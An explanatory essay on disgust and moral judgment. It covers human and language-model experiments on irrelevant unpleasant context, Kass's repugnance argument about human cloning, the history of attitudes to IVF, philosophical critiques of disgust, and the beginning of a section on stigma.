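Most of the early experiments compared disgust with no particular feeling, so any effect might have come from feeling bad in general. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, compared disgust with another unpleasant experience. They asked 77 students to judge 12 acts while holding a gloved hand in one of three tubs. One tub held lukewarm water, another held ice water, and the third held a mixture of mushroom soup, chicken soup, black beans and fried gluten, which the researchers told the students was vomit.

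The ice water had the larger effect. For moderate offences such as lying to a good friend, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 7 was 3.42 with lukewarm water, 3.62 with the "vomit" and 4.08 with ice water. Only the difference between ice water and lukewarm water was significant. However, the students found the ice water more uncomfortable than they found the "vomit" disgusting, so the ice water may have been the stronger experience.

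For a second study, with 61 students, the researchers removed the gloves, which made the two experiences more nearly equal. Half of the 20 offences now involved impurity, such as urinating on somebody's car door handle. The contents of the tub made no significant difference to how wrong students thought any of the offences were, but did affect how much punishment they wanted. Students with a hand in the vomit wanted relatively more punishment for impure offences than for others, while those with a hand in ice water wanted relatively less. Moral foundations theory predicts this sort of specific link, but neither group differed significantly from the students in lukewarm water, and each group had only about 20 people.

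A recent experiment in Guangzhou tested the same link with smells. In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 36 undergraduates judge the same six acts on three occasions, near an open bottle of strawberry essence, fishy essence or plain water. Most said the fishy smell disgusted them. If disgust has a special tie to sanctity, the smell should have made students judge acts like drinking urine more harshly, but it had no significant effect on those judgments. It significantly affected judgments of harmful acts, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, but only when compared with strawberry and not with plain water.

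Disgust can also seem to make moral judgments more lenient. *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity* (Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which students in Singapore saw disgusted faces, too briefly to notice them, before considering dilemmas where harming one person would bring about a better outcome overall. Students called the harm acceptable 56 per cent of the time after disgusted faces and 50 per cent after neutral ones, although the researchers had expected the disgusted faces to make them less accepting. When the faces stayed on screen long enough to see, the average effect disappeared. The students also felt no more disgusted after the disgusted faces than after the neutral ones, so we may learn little from the experiment about the feeling itself. Chance could reasonably explain much of the early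 literature, given such small samples and results in several directions.

In large samples, people who are easily disgusted do tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined results from more than 72,000 people and found a correlation of 0.23. But people also differ in upbringing, religion and much else, so the correlation can't show that feeling disgust changes a person's moral judgment.

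### Unpleasant text in front of a moral question

A language model can't smell anything, but its answer depends on all the text it is given. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short passages and 30 images that are irrelevant to the moral questions that follow them. A third of each set is pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. In one pleasant passage, you read the newspaper over breakfast. In an unpleasant one, you are waiting outside a train station when a drunk man who smells of urine and old sweat grabs your sleeve, and you try to hide your nausea. The unpleasant images include garbage.

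One of their tests closely resembles the experiments on people. Four models read a passage and then answered 500 questions about whether some everyday action is wrong. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to the answers "It's good", "It's acceptable" and "It's wrong". The table gives the average probability of "It's wrong".

| Model | No passage | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
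|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.9% | 16.3% | 16.9% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.4% | 35.8% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.3% | 75.1% | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 35.5% | 32.8% |

Unpleasant passages raised Qwen3-4B's figure by 21 percentage points. Adding any passage accounts for some of that increase, so neutral passages are a fairer baseline, and against them the increase was still 16 points. Gemma changed by about as much. GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four, changed by only four points after unpleasant text and by more after neutral text, so the unpleasantness didn't cause the change.

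The pattern did not hold for longer questions. The researchers also gave the models 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Qwen3-4B, which had become harsher about one-line actions, was more lenient here. After an unpleasant passage, the probability that it would blame the poster alone fell from 49 to 12 per cent. Neutral and pleasant passages lowered it too, to 22 and 23 per cent. The passages also had no significant effect on how much the models' explanations drew on purity or any other moral foundation. If unpleasant text works by bringing sanctity to mind, the explanations should have drawn more on purity.

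In a third test, the models had to choose between two actions, one of which was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver or ignoring him. Unpleasant passages cut the probability that Llama would choose the better action from 96 to 67 per cent, the most dramatic result in the paper. But neutral passages had already cut it to 76, so about two thirds of the drop had nothing to do with unpleasantness. Images had much weaker effects than text, and unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the better choice by at most about one percentage point.

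Shaw and colleagues tried two remedies on these clear-cut choices. One was an instruction to ignore morally irrelevant context. They report that it did not work consistently and conclude that the bias is deeply embedded, but their results vary more than that suggests. In Qwen3-4B, the gap between neutral and unpleasant passages shrank from 13 points to 3, while in Gemma it grew from 2 to 3. Llama still did much worse with any passage than with none.

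For the other remedy, the team let Qwen3-4B reason in writing before it answered 50 of the scenarios. The gap fell from 11 points to about 1, but the reasoning still referred to the passage. In one case the model inferred that the user might be in a bad mood because the user's roommate didn't value cleanliness. The researchers did not try either remedy on the questions about whether an action is wrong, so it is unclear whether reasoning would also make those verdicts less sensitive to the passage.

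We can't tell from the study how much of this is due to disgust, because it reports one figure for all unpleasant passages together, and the scene at the station is frightening as well as foul. A test modeled on the ice-water experiment would compare passages about stench with equally unpleasant ones about cold or pain.

### When the narrator feels disgust

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, do separate disgust from other emotions. They took 4,678 situations from the same Reddit forum, all about matters people disagree on, such as buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter. Another model, GPT-5.1, rewrote each situation twice, once adding a positive emotion and once a negative one. A typical version begins "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Disgust was one of six negative emotions. Seven models then rated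 all the versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, one of the two smallest models, changed the most, by an average of +1.21 points for positive emotions and −1.15 for negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by +0.12 and −0.24, and Gemini-3-Flash's by −0.12 and −0.17. Within the Llama family, too, the larger model's ratings changed less than the smaller one's.

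These averages understate how much negative emotions affect the strongest models' ratings. Remorse raised ratings, presumably because a person who feels remorse has recognised a fault, and this partly offset the effect of the other negative emotions. Excluding remorse doubles GPT-5.1's average drop to 0.47 points. Disgust and anger lowered ratings more consistently. In a second set of 1,008 claims about what somebody deserves, disgust lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ratings of the unreasonable claims by 1.38 points, and anger lowered them by 1.08.

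Four people rated 100 of the situations for comparison. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, so negative emotions made them slightly more lenient. Disgust had no consistent effect on them. Four raters are too few to support Saim and Jiang's conclusion that models overreact to emotion and people don't. One of the four responded as most of the models did, and the others varied widely. If GPT-5.1 used the six negative emotions about equally often, each person saw disgust only about 17 times.

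The instructions may also have created some of the effect, because the models had to consider how much the added emotion changes the acceptability of the act and write a sentence comparing each new version with the original. Anyone given this task will look for a difference. If an experimenter asked people to consider how the smell in the room affected their verdict, the experiment would no longer be testing incidental disgust.

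### What the comparison can bear

In both studies the models read about disgust, whereas most of the people in the earlier experiments smelled, tasted or touched something. Researchers have found representations of emotions inside some models, but neither study looked for one of disgust. The nearest human equivalent is Laurent and Li's *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024), in which 275 people also only read about a man who either shoplifts or masturbates in a shop's restroom. In some versions he snacks on dead skin from his feet while watching television, and in others he snacks on chips. Readers rated the skin-eater's moral character as worse, 4.6 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale of immorality, but did not judge what he did in the shop significantly more harshly, so they seem to have judged the person and the act separately. Neither study of models asked about the two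 separately, so a model's harsher judgment of an act may partly reflect its judgment of the person who did it.

Another difference is that disgust in a story can be evidence of a motive, whereas fart spray gives participants no information about the acts on the questionnaire. Suppose a father writes, "Out of disgust, I completely cut my teenage daughter off from the internet." He may have been punishing her when he should have been protecting her, and a sensible reader might well think worse of him than of a father who did the same out of compassion. Saim and Jiang left out any explanation of the emotion so that it would work as a pure signal, but a reader will still take it as a motive. Part of what they measured is therefore ordinary moral reasoning about motives, and a model that ignored the father's disgust altogether would give worse advice.

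This objection has less force against Shaw and colleagues, whose passage about a drunk man has no connection with the question that follows. Even so, a reader might look for a connection, because people seldom put a paragraph in front of a question for no reason. In the test about wrong actions, the passage was also in the system prompt, where developers normally tell a model what role to play. The prompt described what "you" had just been through and then instructed "you" to evaluate a scenario. A model might reasonably treat this as a character to act out.

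### Why a model can show an effect that people mostly don't

The experiments give little reason to think that a passing feeling of disgust changes people's moral verdicts. This removes what many philosophers treated as the most direct evidence that disgust causes moral judgment in general. Disgust at the act itself could still affect judgment. Someone who recoils from what Julie and Mark did may condemn them because of that feeling, and experiments with a sticky desk can't test whether they do. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* gives some reason to doubt that disgust at the act has this effect. Its participants associated disgust mostly with signs of infection, including in morally good acts such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. Once the researchers separated infection from immorality, disgust had little to do with how wrong people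 thought an act was.

The smell experiments therefore can't supply the premise for a debunking argument against the judgment that incest is wrong. That argument needs evidence about incest in particular, such as the finding that people who grew up with a sibling condemn it more strongly.

Small models may show the effect because of patterns in their training text, which would have little to do with emotion. Writers link filth with wrongdoing more closely than real smells do in people's minds. Novelists, for example, give villains bad teeth and squalid rooms. Many people also believe that a foul mood makes for harsh judgments, and the training text presumably includes plenty of confident summaries of Schnall's experiments from before other researchers failed to replicate them. A model could therefore learn to predict condemnation after a bad smell, even if real smells barely change people's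 judgments. Qwen3-4B's remark about the user's bad mood fits this explanation, because it is a guess about how a person would react. Shaw and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for bad behaviour. Stories often use a bad experience to excuse it, so a model that predicts the likely next step will sometimes produce the worse one.

People can also notice that a smell comes from the bin and disregard it, which a model answering in a single word cannot do. Written reasoning gives a model room to do this, which may be why it nearly removed the effect in Qwen3-4B. Researchers could test whether a model is treating the passage as a clue by telling it that somebody pasted the passage in by accident. If it is, the effect should shrink.

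The practical risk for developers is that an unpleasant detail will affect an AI system's judgment on an unrelated question. A user might complain about her flatmate's mouldy dishes and then ask whether it was wrong of the flatmate to refuse her a loan. A developer can check for this by changing the dishes from mouldy to clean and seeing whether the verdict on the loan changes. This check doesn't require a view on whether disgust is a good guide to morality, because even someone who thinks disgust detects real wrongs has no reason to want the dishes to count against the flatmate's decision about the loan.

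## Human cloning: is repugnance evidence that something is wrong?

Someone who is disgusted by an act itself may have noticed something wrong with it, even if disgust caused by a stray smell is no evidence about right and wrong. The best-known defence of the idea that disgust can reveal wrongness comes from the debate about cloning.

In February 1997 British scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult ewe's udder cell, which gave the lamb nearly all of that ewe's genes. President Clinton barred federal funding for research on cloning people and asked a national commission to report on the ethics within ninety days. Leon Kass, a doctor and biochemist at the University of Chicago who later chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, testified before the commission. He turned his testimony into a magazine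 essay that June and expanded it for a law review the next year. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) argues that the revulsion people feel at human cloning is evidence against it.

### Kass's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Human cloning revolts almost everyone. Kass hears words like "grotesque" and "repulsive" from believers and atheists, and from scientists as well as the public. Even Dolly's creator said he would find it offensive to clone a person.
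2. Revulsion can be right when nobody can fully justify it. Kass asks whether anyone has an argument equal to the horror of father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, or even rape and murder. Nobody thinks the horror suspect for lack of one.
3. Revulsion at cloning is of this kind. People recoil because they sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear, and not because cloning is strange or new.
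4. Widespread revulsion is therefore prima facie evidence of a wrong, meaning evidence that stands until somebody rebuts it. Those who dismiss it as timidity or superstition have the burden of proof.

Kass also concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. The concession was already in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the 1997 magazine article where he first set out the case, so he did not add it later to appease critics. He claims that revulsion is evidence, which can be good without being conclusive.

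Some of the examples in the second step support Kass better than others. Rape and murder have victims, and anyone can explain why these acts are wrong. Incest and the treatment of corpses support him better, but as the story of Julie and Mark shows, people disagree about whether the horror at these rests on reasons. Kass also lists only cases that horrify nearly everybody. A critic could list other things that once revolted people for no good reason, and Kass concedes that such things exist.

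The argument therefore depends on the third step. Kass needs a way to show that revulsion at cloning belongs with revulsion at cannibalism and not with past revulsions that were mistaken. He can't tell from the feeling itself, since people whose revulsion is mistaken also think that somebody is violating what they rightly hold dear. Kass therefore explains what he thinks the revulsion is about. He argues that cloning would confuse a child's identity, because the child would have a genotype "that has already lived" and people would keep comparing the two lives. It would also make procreation more like manufacture and give parents despotic control over a child they had designed as a copy. He also objects that any first attempt would be an unethical experiment on the child, and notes that the Dolly team transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb.

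A reader can weigh these objections without feeling any revulsion. Better technique might answer the last of them. Identical twins share their genes and cope well enough, though they don't grow up being compared to a life that has already been lived. The revulsion adds little if the objections succeed, because they are then a case against cloning on their own. If they fail, Kass has only the revulsion left and no independent reason to trust it.

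Opinion polls give his third step some support. Gallup found that 88 per cent of Americans thought cloning humans morally wrong in 2001, and 86 per cent thought so in May 2026. If people had objected only because cloning was new, their opposition should have softened over those 25 years. People also distinguish between uses. In one survey, 59 per cent favoured cloning human organs for transplants, while 8 per cent favoured cloning meant to produce a baby, so most do not object to the laboratory technique itself. But Gallup asked whether cloning is wrong, not whether it is disgusting. And as far as anyone knows, there are no cloned people, so the public has never had the experience of meeting one, which might change its mind.

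### Midgley and the "yuk factor"

Supporters of genetic engineering often dismiss the public's disgust as "the yuk factor", a feeling that politicians must respect but that has no place in serious argument. The British philosopher Mary Midgley thought this rested on a false division between reason and feeling. In *The Myths We Live By* (2003), she argues that feelings always contain thoughts, often ones people have not yet put into words, and that anyone who seriously judges something to be wrong will have strong feelings about it. In her view, a person with only a theoretical interest in slavery or torture has missed the point of morality.

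Midgley does not conclude that disgust is reliable, because it can come from unfamiliarity, chance associations, or a mere physical aversion such as a horror of cats. People therefore have to work out what thought the feeling contains and weigh it against other thoughts. For example, someone who calls contraception unnatural may mean that it interferes with a central part of human social and emotional life. Others can understand and discuss this objection even if they think the benefits matter more. She thinks disgust at genetic engineering contains a worry about treating species as unreal and nature as infinitely malleable.

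Kass and Midgley both think disgust can contain more than people can at first put into words. Kass thinks its deepest wisdom may be beyond what reason can express, so it matters little if people try to explain their disgust and find little to say. On Midgley's approach, that failure suggests the feeling was only an aversion. Her approach is easier to defend because it gives people a way to find out they were wrong. It also gives disgust less authority, since it puts no special burden of proof on people who defend what others find disgusting.

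### What happened with in vitro fertilisation

Critics of Kass often cite in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg in a dish and transfer the embryo to a womb. The theologian Paul Ramsey, whom Kass admired, wrote against it in a leading medical journal in 1972. In *On In Vitro Fertilization* (Ramsey, 2021), a paper that an anti-abortion group has reissued from its archive, he opposed allowing it. The bioethicist John Lantos recalls that Ramsey objected because the children could not consent to the research that created them. James Watson, who had won a Nobel prize for work on the structure of DNA, assumed that the babies would have birth defects and that doctors would need to kill them. Researchers in the field could not get grants.

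Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe went ahead without them, and Louise Brown, the first "test-tube baby", was born in Oldham on 25 July 1978. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* reports that her family received vicious hate mail. But in a Gallup survey of 2,684 American adults from 4 to 7 August, described in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003), 60 per cent favoured the procedure and 28 per cent opposed it. Fifty-three per cent said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child, and 36 per cent said they would not.

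Approval of IVF seems to have grown since then. According to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, Australian support for its use by infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001. In the United States, 12 per cent called using IVF morally wrong in 2013. By May 2024, 82 per cent found it acceptable and 10 per cent wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. The American questions are not strictly comparable, because the 1978 interviewers offered a reason with each answer, such as opposing IVF because it was "not natural" or favouring it because it would help childless couples, while the later surveys asked about right and wrong.

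These figures don't fit the familiar story that the public was disgusted by in vitro fertilisation and then got over it. The outrage before 1978 came largely from theologians, scientists and politicians, whose views are poor evidence of what most people felt. Gallup's August survey doesn't show how people felt beforehand either, because by then everyone had heard about a healthy baby. People can also object that something isn't natural without being disgusted by it. *Happy Birthday Louise*, by the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, says the first reaction was wonder and hope, and accuses some people of rewriting the history now that the public opposes cloning. The group isn't neutral, but the polls are consistent with its account. A prominent minority condemned a practice that most people were soon glad to have.

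Wide acceptance also doesn't prove the minority wrong. Kass quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who says man gets used to everything, "the beast!", and he lists in vitro fertilisation among the practices that have accustomed people to the idea of cloning. He would read the same polls as evidence that people have grown numb. Nor do people always become more accepting over time. In May 2026 Gallup found acceptance of birth control, gambling and animal cloning at record lows. The share of Americans who accept animal cloning had fallen from 40 per cent in 2018 to 27 per cent.

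Watson's prediction about IVF was false, and over five million births had followed by 2017. Healthy births don't refute Ramsey's objection about consent, but children conceived in the usual way don't consent to the risks either. In his account of what revulsion detects, Kass holds that making a child without sex and intimacy is "inherently dehumanizing", however well the child turns out. That would include a married couple who use IVF because the woman's fallopian tubes are blocked. Anyone who is confident that this couple did nothing dehumanising has a reason to doubt Kass about cloning as well. The remaining dispute is about whether it is acceptable to destroy spare embryos. Americans are divided 49 to 43 per cent on this question, and the answer depends mostly on what an embryo is.

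Revulsion at interracial marriage was more clearly mistaken. Clark and Fessler (2015) point out in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research* that laws against such marriages were once the norm in the United States, and that defenders of these laws used the language of purity. Today even the great majority of self-described conservatives approve of interracial marriage, and few people would say that wisdom was lost as attitudes changed.

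### When revulsion was right

Midgley offers two cases on the other side. In the first, a few sixteenth-century writers, including Montaigne, expressed disgust at judicial torture and cruel punishments, which nearly everybody else took for granted. People listened because the feeling was so strong, and gradually came to agree. Over the next two centuries, a movement formed around the idea that inflicting needless suffering is bad.

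This is a good example of a feeling that came before the arguments. But it does not help Kass, who relies on revulsion being widespread. Most people in Montaigne's day accepted torture, so Kass's rule would have left the burden of proof on Montaigne. It is also hard to say how much disgust contributed. Midgley herself describes growing sympathy for people in pain, which may have been enough without disgust.

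Her other case is mad cow disease. To save money, British farmers gave their cattle feed containing sheep's brains and other animal waste. This apparently gave the cattle a sheep disease, and people who ate the beef then developed a fatal brain illness. Many people in Britain said the industry had got what it asked for. Midgley thinks they had a point. In her view, the farmers' original wrong was to disregard what kind of animal a cow is, and doing so tends to make animals ill in one way or another.

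The people she describes were speaking after the outbreak, when it was easy to say that one could have expected it. Even if feeding sheep's brains to cows had disgusted everyone beforehand, the case would mainly support disgust in its original role of guarding against bad food and infection, where nobody doubts that it is useful. That would be little reason to trust disgust about cloning, which threatens nobody with infection.

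### False alarms and contamination

The philosopher Daniel Kelly thinks disgust is a poor guide to morality because it originally served to protect against infection. An animal that eats infected meat may die, while one that refuses good meat goes hungry for a few hours. Suppose, for illustration, that an infection is 99 times as bad as a missed meal. The animal should then refuse any meat with more than a 1 per cent chance of being infected, even though 99 in 100 pieces right at that threshold would be safe. An emotion that evolved under such pressure will have what Kelly, quoted by Clark and Fessler, calls a "hair trigger".

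False alarms do much more harm in moral life. If a country bans a fertility treatment because it seems disgusting, some couples never have the child they wanted. Kelly also worries about false alarms because disgust at a person easily leads to treating that person as less than human. He would rather not use disgust even for a good cause.

Victor Kumar, another philosopher, replies that the argument carries over only if moral disgust works like disgust at food. People lose good partners if they suspect cheating too readily and lose money if they suspect it too rarely, so erring heavily in either direction has no advantage. Kumar proposes that people learn moral disgust through a separate process that is less prone to false alarms. Some evidence counts against a clean separation. Infants avoid a new toy after seeing an adult react to it with disgust, although a toy is neither food nor a source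 of infection, and evolution tends to reuse old mechanisms. Kumar's reply is also weakest for the cases Kass needs it to cover, because disgust at cloning, incest or corpses has far more to do with bodies than with cheating.

Martha Nussbaum objects to the thought inside the emotion. To be disgusted is to regard something as a contaminant, and people's ideas about contamination are often magical, as with the sterilised cockroach in the juice and the murderer's clothes. Nussbaum adds that disgust expresses a wish to be something other than an animal that decays and dies, which nobody can be. She thinks anger and guilt can have a place in moral and legal judgment but that disgust can't. (Her further argument, that people project disgust onto whole groups, concerns stigma and the law.)

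This objection fits Kass's wording closely. He asks whether cloning is the "pollution and perversion" of human begetting, but it is unclear what would be polluted. A cloned child would carry no taint that could spread to anybody. Kass could answer that he means "pollution" loosely, as damage to the way people understand parents and children. But he should then be able to describe that damage, as he tries to do in his objections about identity and control, and the talk of pollution becomes unnecessary.

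For some wrongs the idea of contamination may be accurate. Kumar and Alexandra Plakias argue that cheating, hypocrisy and exploitation spoil cooperation for everyone around the culprit, and that shunning is a suitable response. On this view, disgust correctly represents a fraudster as contaminating. But people can name the victims of fraud, so they don't need disgust to find out that fraud is wrong, though it might still help them act on what they know.

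### Debunking, and how far it spreads

Peter Singer and Joshua Greene attack moral intuitions more generally by asking where they come from. Applied to cloning, the argument would go as follows. People judge cloning wrong because it disgusts them. Their disgust comes from a defence against infection, extended to whatever their parents and neighbours happened to find disgusting. That process would have produced the same reaction whether or not cloning was wrong, so the reaction is no evidence that it is. Greene adds that gut reactions deserve least trust on unfamiliar problems, which would include human cloning, because neither evolution nor culture nor experience has had the chance to adapt our reactions to them.

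If the debunking argument works, it removes one piece of evidence against cloning but gives no reason to think cloning is all right. Its first premise is also uncertain. Kass's main evidence that people feel disgust is the words they use, and they may say "repugnant" because they have already judged cloning to be very wrong. If so, both the debunking argument and Kass's argument fail.

Clark and Fessler defend moral disgust, but they reject Kass's argument on similar grounds. They argue that people absorb local rules and come to feel them as obvious facts about the world, so what seems plainly disgusting in one culture may leave people in another unmoved. Kass thinks that nature supports lasting monogamous marriage, but most human societies allow men to have several wives. Many people in those societies would presumably find that just as natural, so the feeling rests only on where a person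 happened to grow up.

If that argument works against disgust, it seems to apply to other emotions too. Upbringing also shapes what makes people angry or ashamed. Anger and empathy also evolved, and both go wrong, as when people rage at an innocent suspect, or feel for one child in a photograph but not for a thousand others. Clark and Fessler complain that critics condemn disgust for faults they forgive in other emotions. They also describe circular reasoning in the research literature. Some scholars rank disgust below anger partly because disgust goes with shame, which they think is harmful, but a common reason for thinking shame is harmful is that it leads to anger.

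A critic of disgust needs to show that it is a less reliable moral guide than other emotions. The psychologist Paul Bloom claims that it is. He says that empathy sometimes misleads us, but that a verdict based on disgust is no better than a "coin toss". There is some evidence for a difference, though not for one that large. In experiments, anger varied with how much harm somebody did and whether they meant it, and disgust hardly did. An angry person who learns that the damage was an accident tends to calm down, but a person who learns that a cockroach was sterile still won't drink the juice it touched. This is a reason to trust disgust less than anger, and it doesn't depend on the fact that disgust evolved.

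An argument from evolutionary origins alone would be much harder to limit to disgust. Parents' love for their children and people's horror of pain also evolved, and Singer wants to keep at least the judgment that suffering is bad. He answers that some principles survive the argument. Evolution would have favoured people who care most about themselves and their kin, so it can't easily explain the belief that a stranger's suffering matters just as much. Critics reply that this belief could be an extension of evolved sympathy, helped by culture. Somebody who only wants to know whether to trust a feeling of disgust doesn't need to settle this dispute and can rely on the comparison between emotions.

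### Can people train their disgust?

Advocates of disgust sometimes grant that it is unreliable and propose to improve it. They point to medical students, who mind touching corpses less after months of dissection, and to new mothers, who grow used to dirty nappies. If people can train disgust in this way, they might unlearn mistaken disgust and keep the rest.

The philosopher Charlie Kurth, who wrote the Scientific American essay, draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence. The mothers' disgust fell most for their own babies' nappies, which suggests that affection was masking it. The medical students got used to the cold bodies in the dissecting room but still felt disgust at touching the warm bodies of people who had just died. Training, if it works at all, seems to reduce disgust only at specific things.

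Kurth does think people can control the disgust they have. A person who faints at blood can adopt a rule such as "If I see blood, I'll take the perspective of a physician", and several studies have found that such rules make the sight less repulsive. Nobody has yet tested them on moral disgust. Even if they work there, a person has to know which reactions to suppress before making the rule. Someone disgusted by cloning can usefully learn to stay calm while thinking about it, but staying calm won't show whether the disgust was right.

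Clark and Fessler defend disgust on different grounds. They think it is valuable for what it communicates, since a person who shows disgust at a betrayal tells others that they recognise the rule and will stand by it. Disgust can serve this purpose for any rule, good or bad. Campaigners have used it against smoking and meat-eating, and people who once might have felt it at interracial couples may now feel it at racists. The defence is plausible, but it doesn't support Kass's argument, because an emotion that supports whatever values a person already has isn't evidence that those values are correct.

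### A worked example

Kass writes that horror is the fitting response to pollution, "and conversely" that general horror is evidence of it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if people felt horror at every case of pollution, they might also feel it where there is none, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often that happens.

As an illustration, suppose that 100 new practices appear and 20 of them are wrong. People feel disgust at 14 of the wrong ones (70 per cent) and 32 of the other 80 (40 per cent). Disgust therefore raises the probability that a practice is wrong from 20 per cent to 14/46, or about 30 per cent. If a practice doesn't disgust people, the probability falls to 6/54, or about 11 per cent.

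Let *b* be the share of practices that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong practices that disgust people, and *f*, the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable practices that disgust people. The probability that a disgusting practice is wrong is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). In the table, *b* is 20 per cent, *h* is 70 per cent, and *f* varies.

| False-alarm rate (invented) | Acceptable practices that disgust people | Chance that a disgusting practice is wrong | Chance that any other practice is wrong |
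|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 78% | 7% |
| 10% | 8 | 64% | 8% |
| 20% | 16 | 47% | 9% |
| 40% | 32 | 30% | 11% |
| 70% | 56 | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 72 | 16% | 43% |

If the false-alarm rate is 70 per cent, disgust is as common at acceptable practices as at wrong ones and carries no information, like Bloom's coin toss. At any lower rate, disgust is some evidence of a wrong, so Kass could be right about that even if Kelly is right that disgust is triggered very easily. But if the defenders of a practice should bear the burden of proof only when the practice is more likely wrong than not, disgust shifts the burden to them only if the false-alarm rate is below 17.5 per cent.

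How low the false-alarm rate needs to be also depends on how people plan to act on the disgust. At 40 per cent, banning everything disgusting would stop 14 wrong practices but also 32 acceptable ones, and 6 wrong ones would still get through. Requiring another year of safety tests is a much smaller burden, and a 30 per cent chance of a serious wrong may well justify it. If instead half of all new practices were wrong, disgust with the same 40 per cent false-alarm rate would raise the probability that a practice is wrong to 64 per cent. Someone who already distrusts reproductive technology will thus find disgust at cloning far more convincing than someone who doesn't, even if both are reasoning well.

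Kass might also say that one person's disgust is weak evidence but that nearly everyone's is strong. This would be true if people reacted independently. With the original numbers, the probability that a practice is wrong would be 43 per cent if it disgusted two independent judges and 57 per cent if it disgusted three. That may be why Kass stresses that atheists recoil as well as believers. But people learn what is disgusting from one another, and by 1997 most of them had seen the same films about mad scientists. A million reactions with a common source may be little better evidence than one. For the same reason, a language model that calls cloning repugnant adds no new evidence, because it learned to say so from people whose reactions have already been counted.

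### Why nobody knows the real rates

To measure the false-alarm rate of disgust, researchers would need a list of practices that disgusted people and a record of which ones were acceptable. Compiling the list would be difficult but possible. To make the record, somebody would have to decide which practices are wrong, and disgust was supposed to help with that decision. Most people would count in vitro fertilisation as a false alarm. A Catholic who accepts the Church's teaching would count it as a correct warning, and Kass might do the same with several things that most Americans now accept. They would calculate different rates from the same history, and each would find that the result supported the view they began with.

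Restricting the list to cases on which everyone agrees, such as torture and interracial marriage, may not show how well disgust performs on disputed ones, because agreement is easiest where there are plain victims or plain prejudice. Memory also distorts the list, because people remember practices that caused an uproar and forget those that briefly disgusted a few people. They also tend to overlook wrongs that disgusted hardly anyone. Leaded petrol poisoned children for decades, but it probably disgusted few people. And if disgust has influenced which practices people now call wrong, some cases count as hits only because of that influence.

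Part of the problem is easier, because disgust often comes with predictions. Watson expected deformed babies, and the births showed he was wrong. Kass expects a cloned child to suffer from constant comparison with the original. Psychologists could look for similar suffering in children whose parents named them after a dead sibling, hoping to get the first child back. The results would bear on one of his objections without anyone first having to decide whether cloning is wrong.

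## Gay men, outcastes and the sick: disgust as a source of stigma

Mistaken disgust at a medical technique may deprive some patients of a treatment, while members of a group that wrongly disgusts others can lose their jobs, friends and legal rights. Social scientists call it stigma when people think less of someone and avoid them because of some characteristic. Martha Nussbaum believes that disgust is one of the main sources of stigma, which is a large part of why she wants lawmakers to ignore disgust.

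### Projective disgust

In a passage from *From Disgust to Humanity* (2010), reprinted in First Things' *Two kinds of disgust*, Nussbaum objects to projective disgust. This occurs when people falsely attribute properties such as filth or contagion to a group and then recoil from its members. She does not object to disgust at what she calls its primary objects, such as faeces and corpses.

Sometimes people project disgust onto a group that does handle disgusting things, as in India, where the people called untouchable cleaned latrines and disposed of corpses. More often the connection is entirely invented. Hitler and other German anti-Semites compared Jews to maggots, and American racists claimed that black people smelled worse than white people. Nussbaum says that people who project disgust also have a fantasy about themselves, because calling others dirty lets them feel pure.

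She explains this with Rozin's idea that disgusting things remind people that they are animals and will die. If a dominant group can treat another group as the animal-like one, its own members feel further from decay. This is the most doubtful part of her account. Clark and Fessler reject the idea that disgust maintains a boundary between humans and animals, and point out that people admire gazelles and treat their dogs as family. But the charge of projection doesn't depend on Rozin's idea. The claim that outsiders are contagious would be just as false if people made it because they feared infection or wanted an excuse to exclude them.

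Nussbaum also concedes that disgust is only one source of stigma, and that a policy may be right even if its supporters talk about how disgusted they are. She objects that the disgust makes their case seem already proven, so nobody looks for the better reasons.

### Devlin, Hart and the sodomy laws

In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that the law stop punishing men for having sex with each other in private. *Social Cohesion and the Legal Enforcement of Morality* quotes the committee's view that some private immorality is "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, then a High Court judge, attacked this view in a 1959 lecture, even though he had given evidence to the committee in favour of reform, as The New York Review of Books pointed out.

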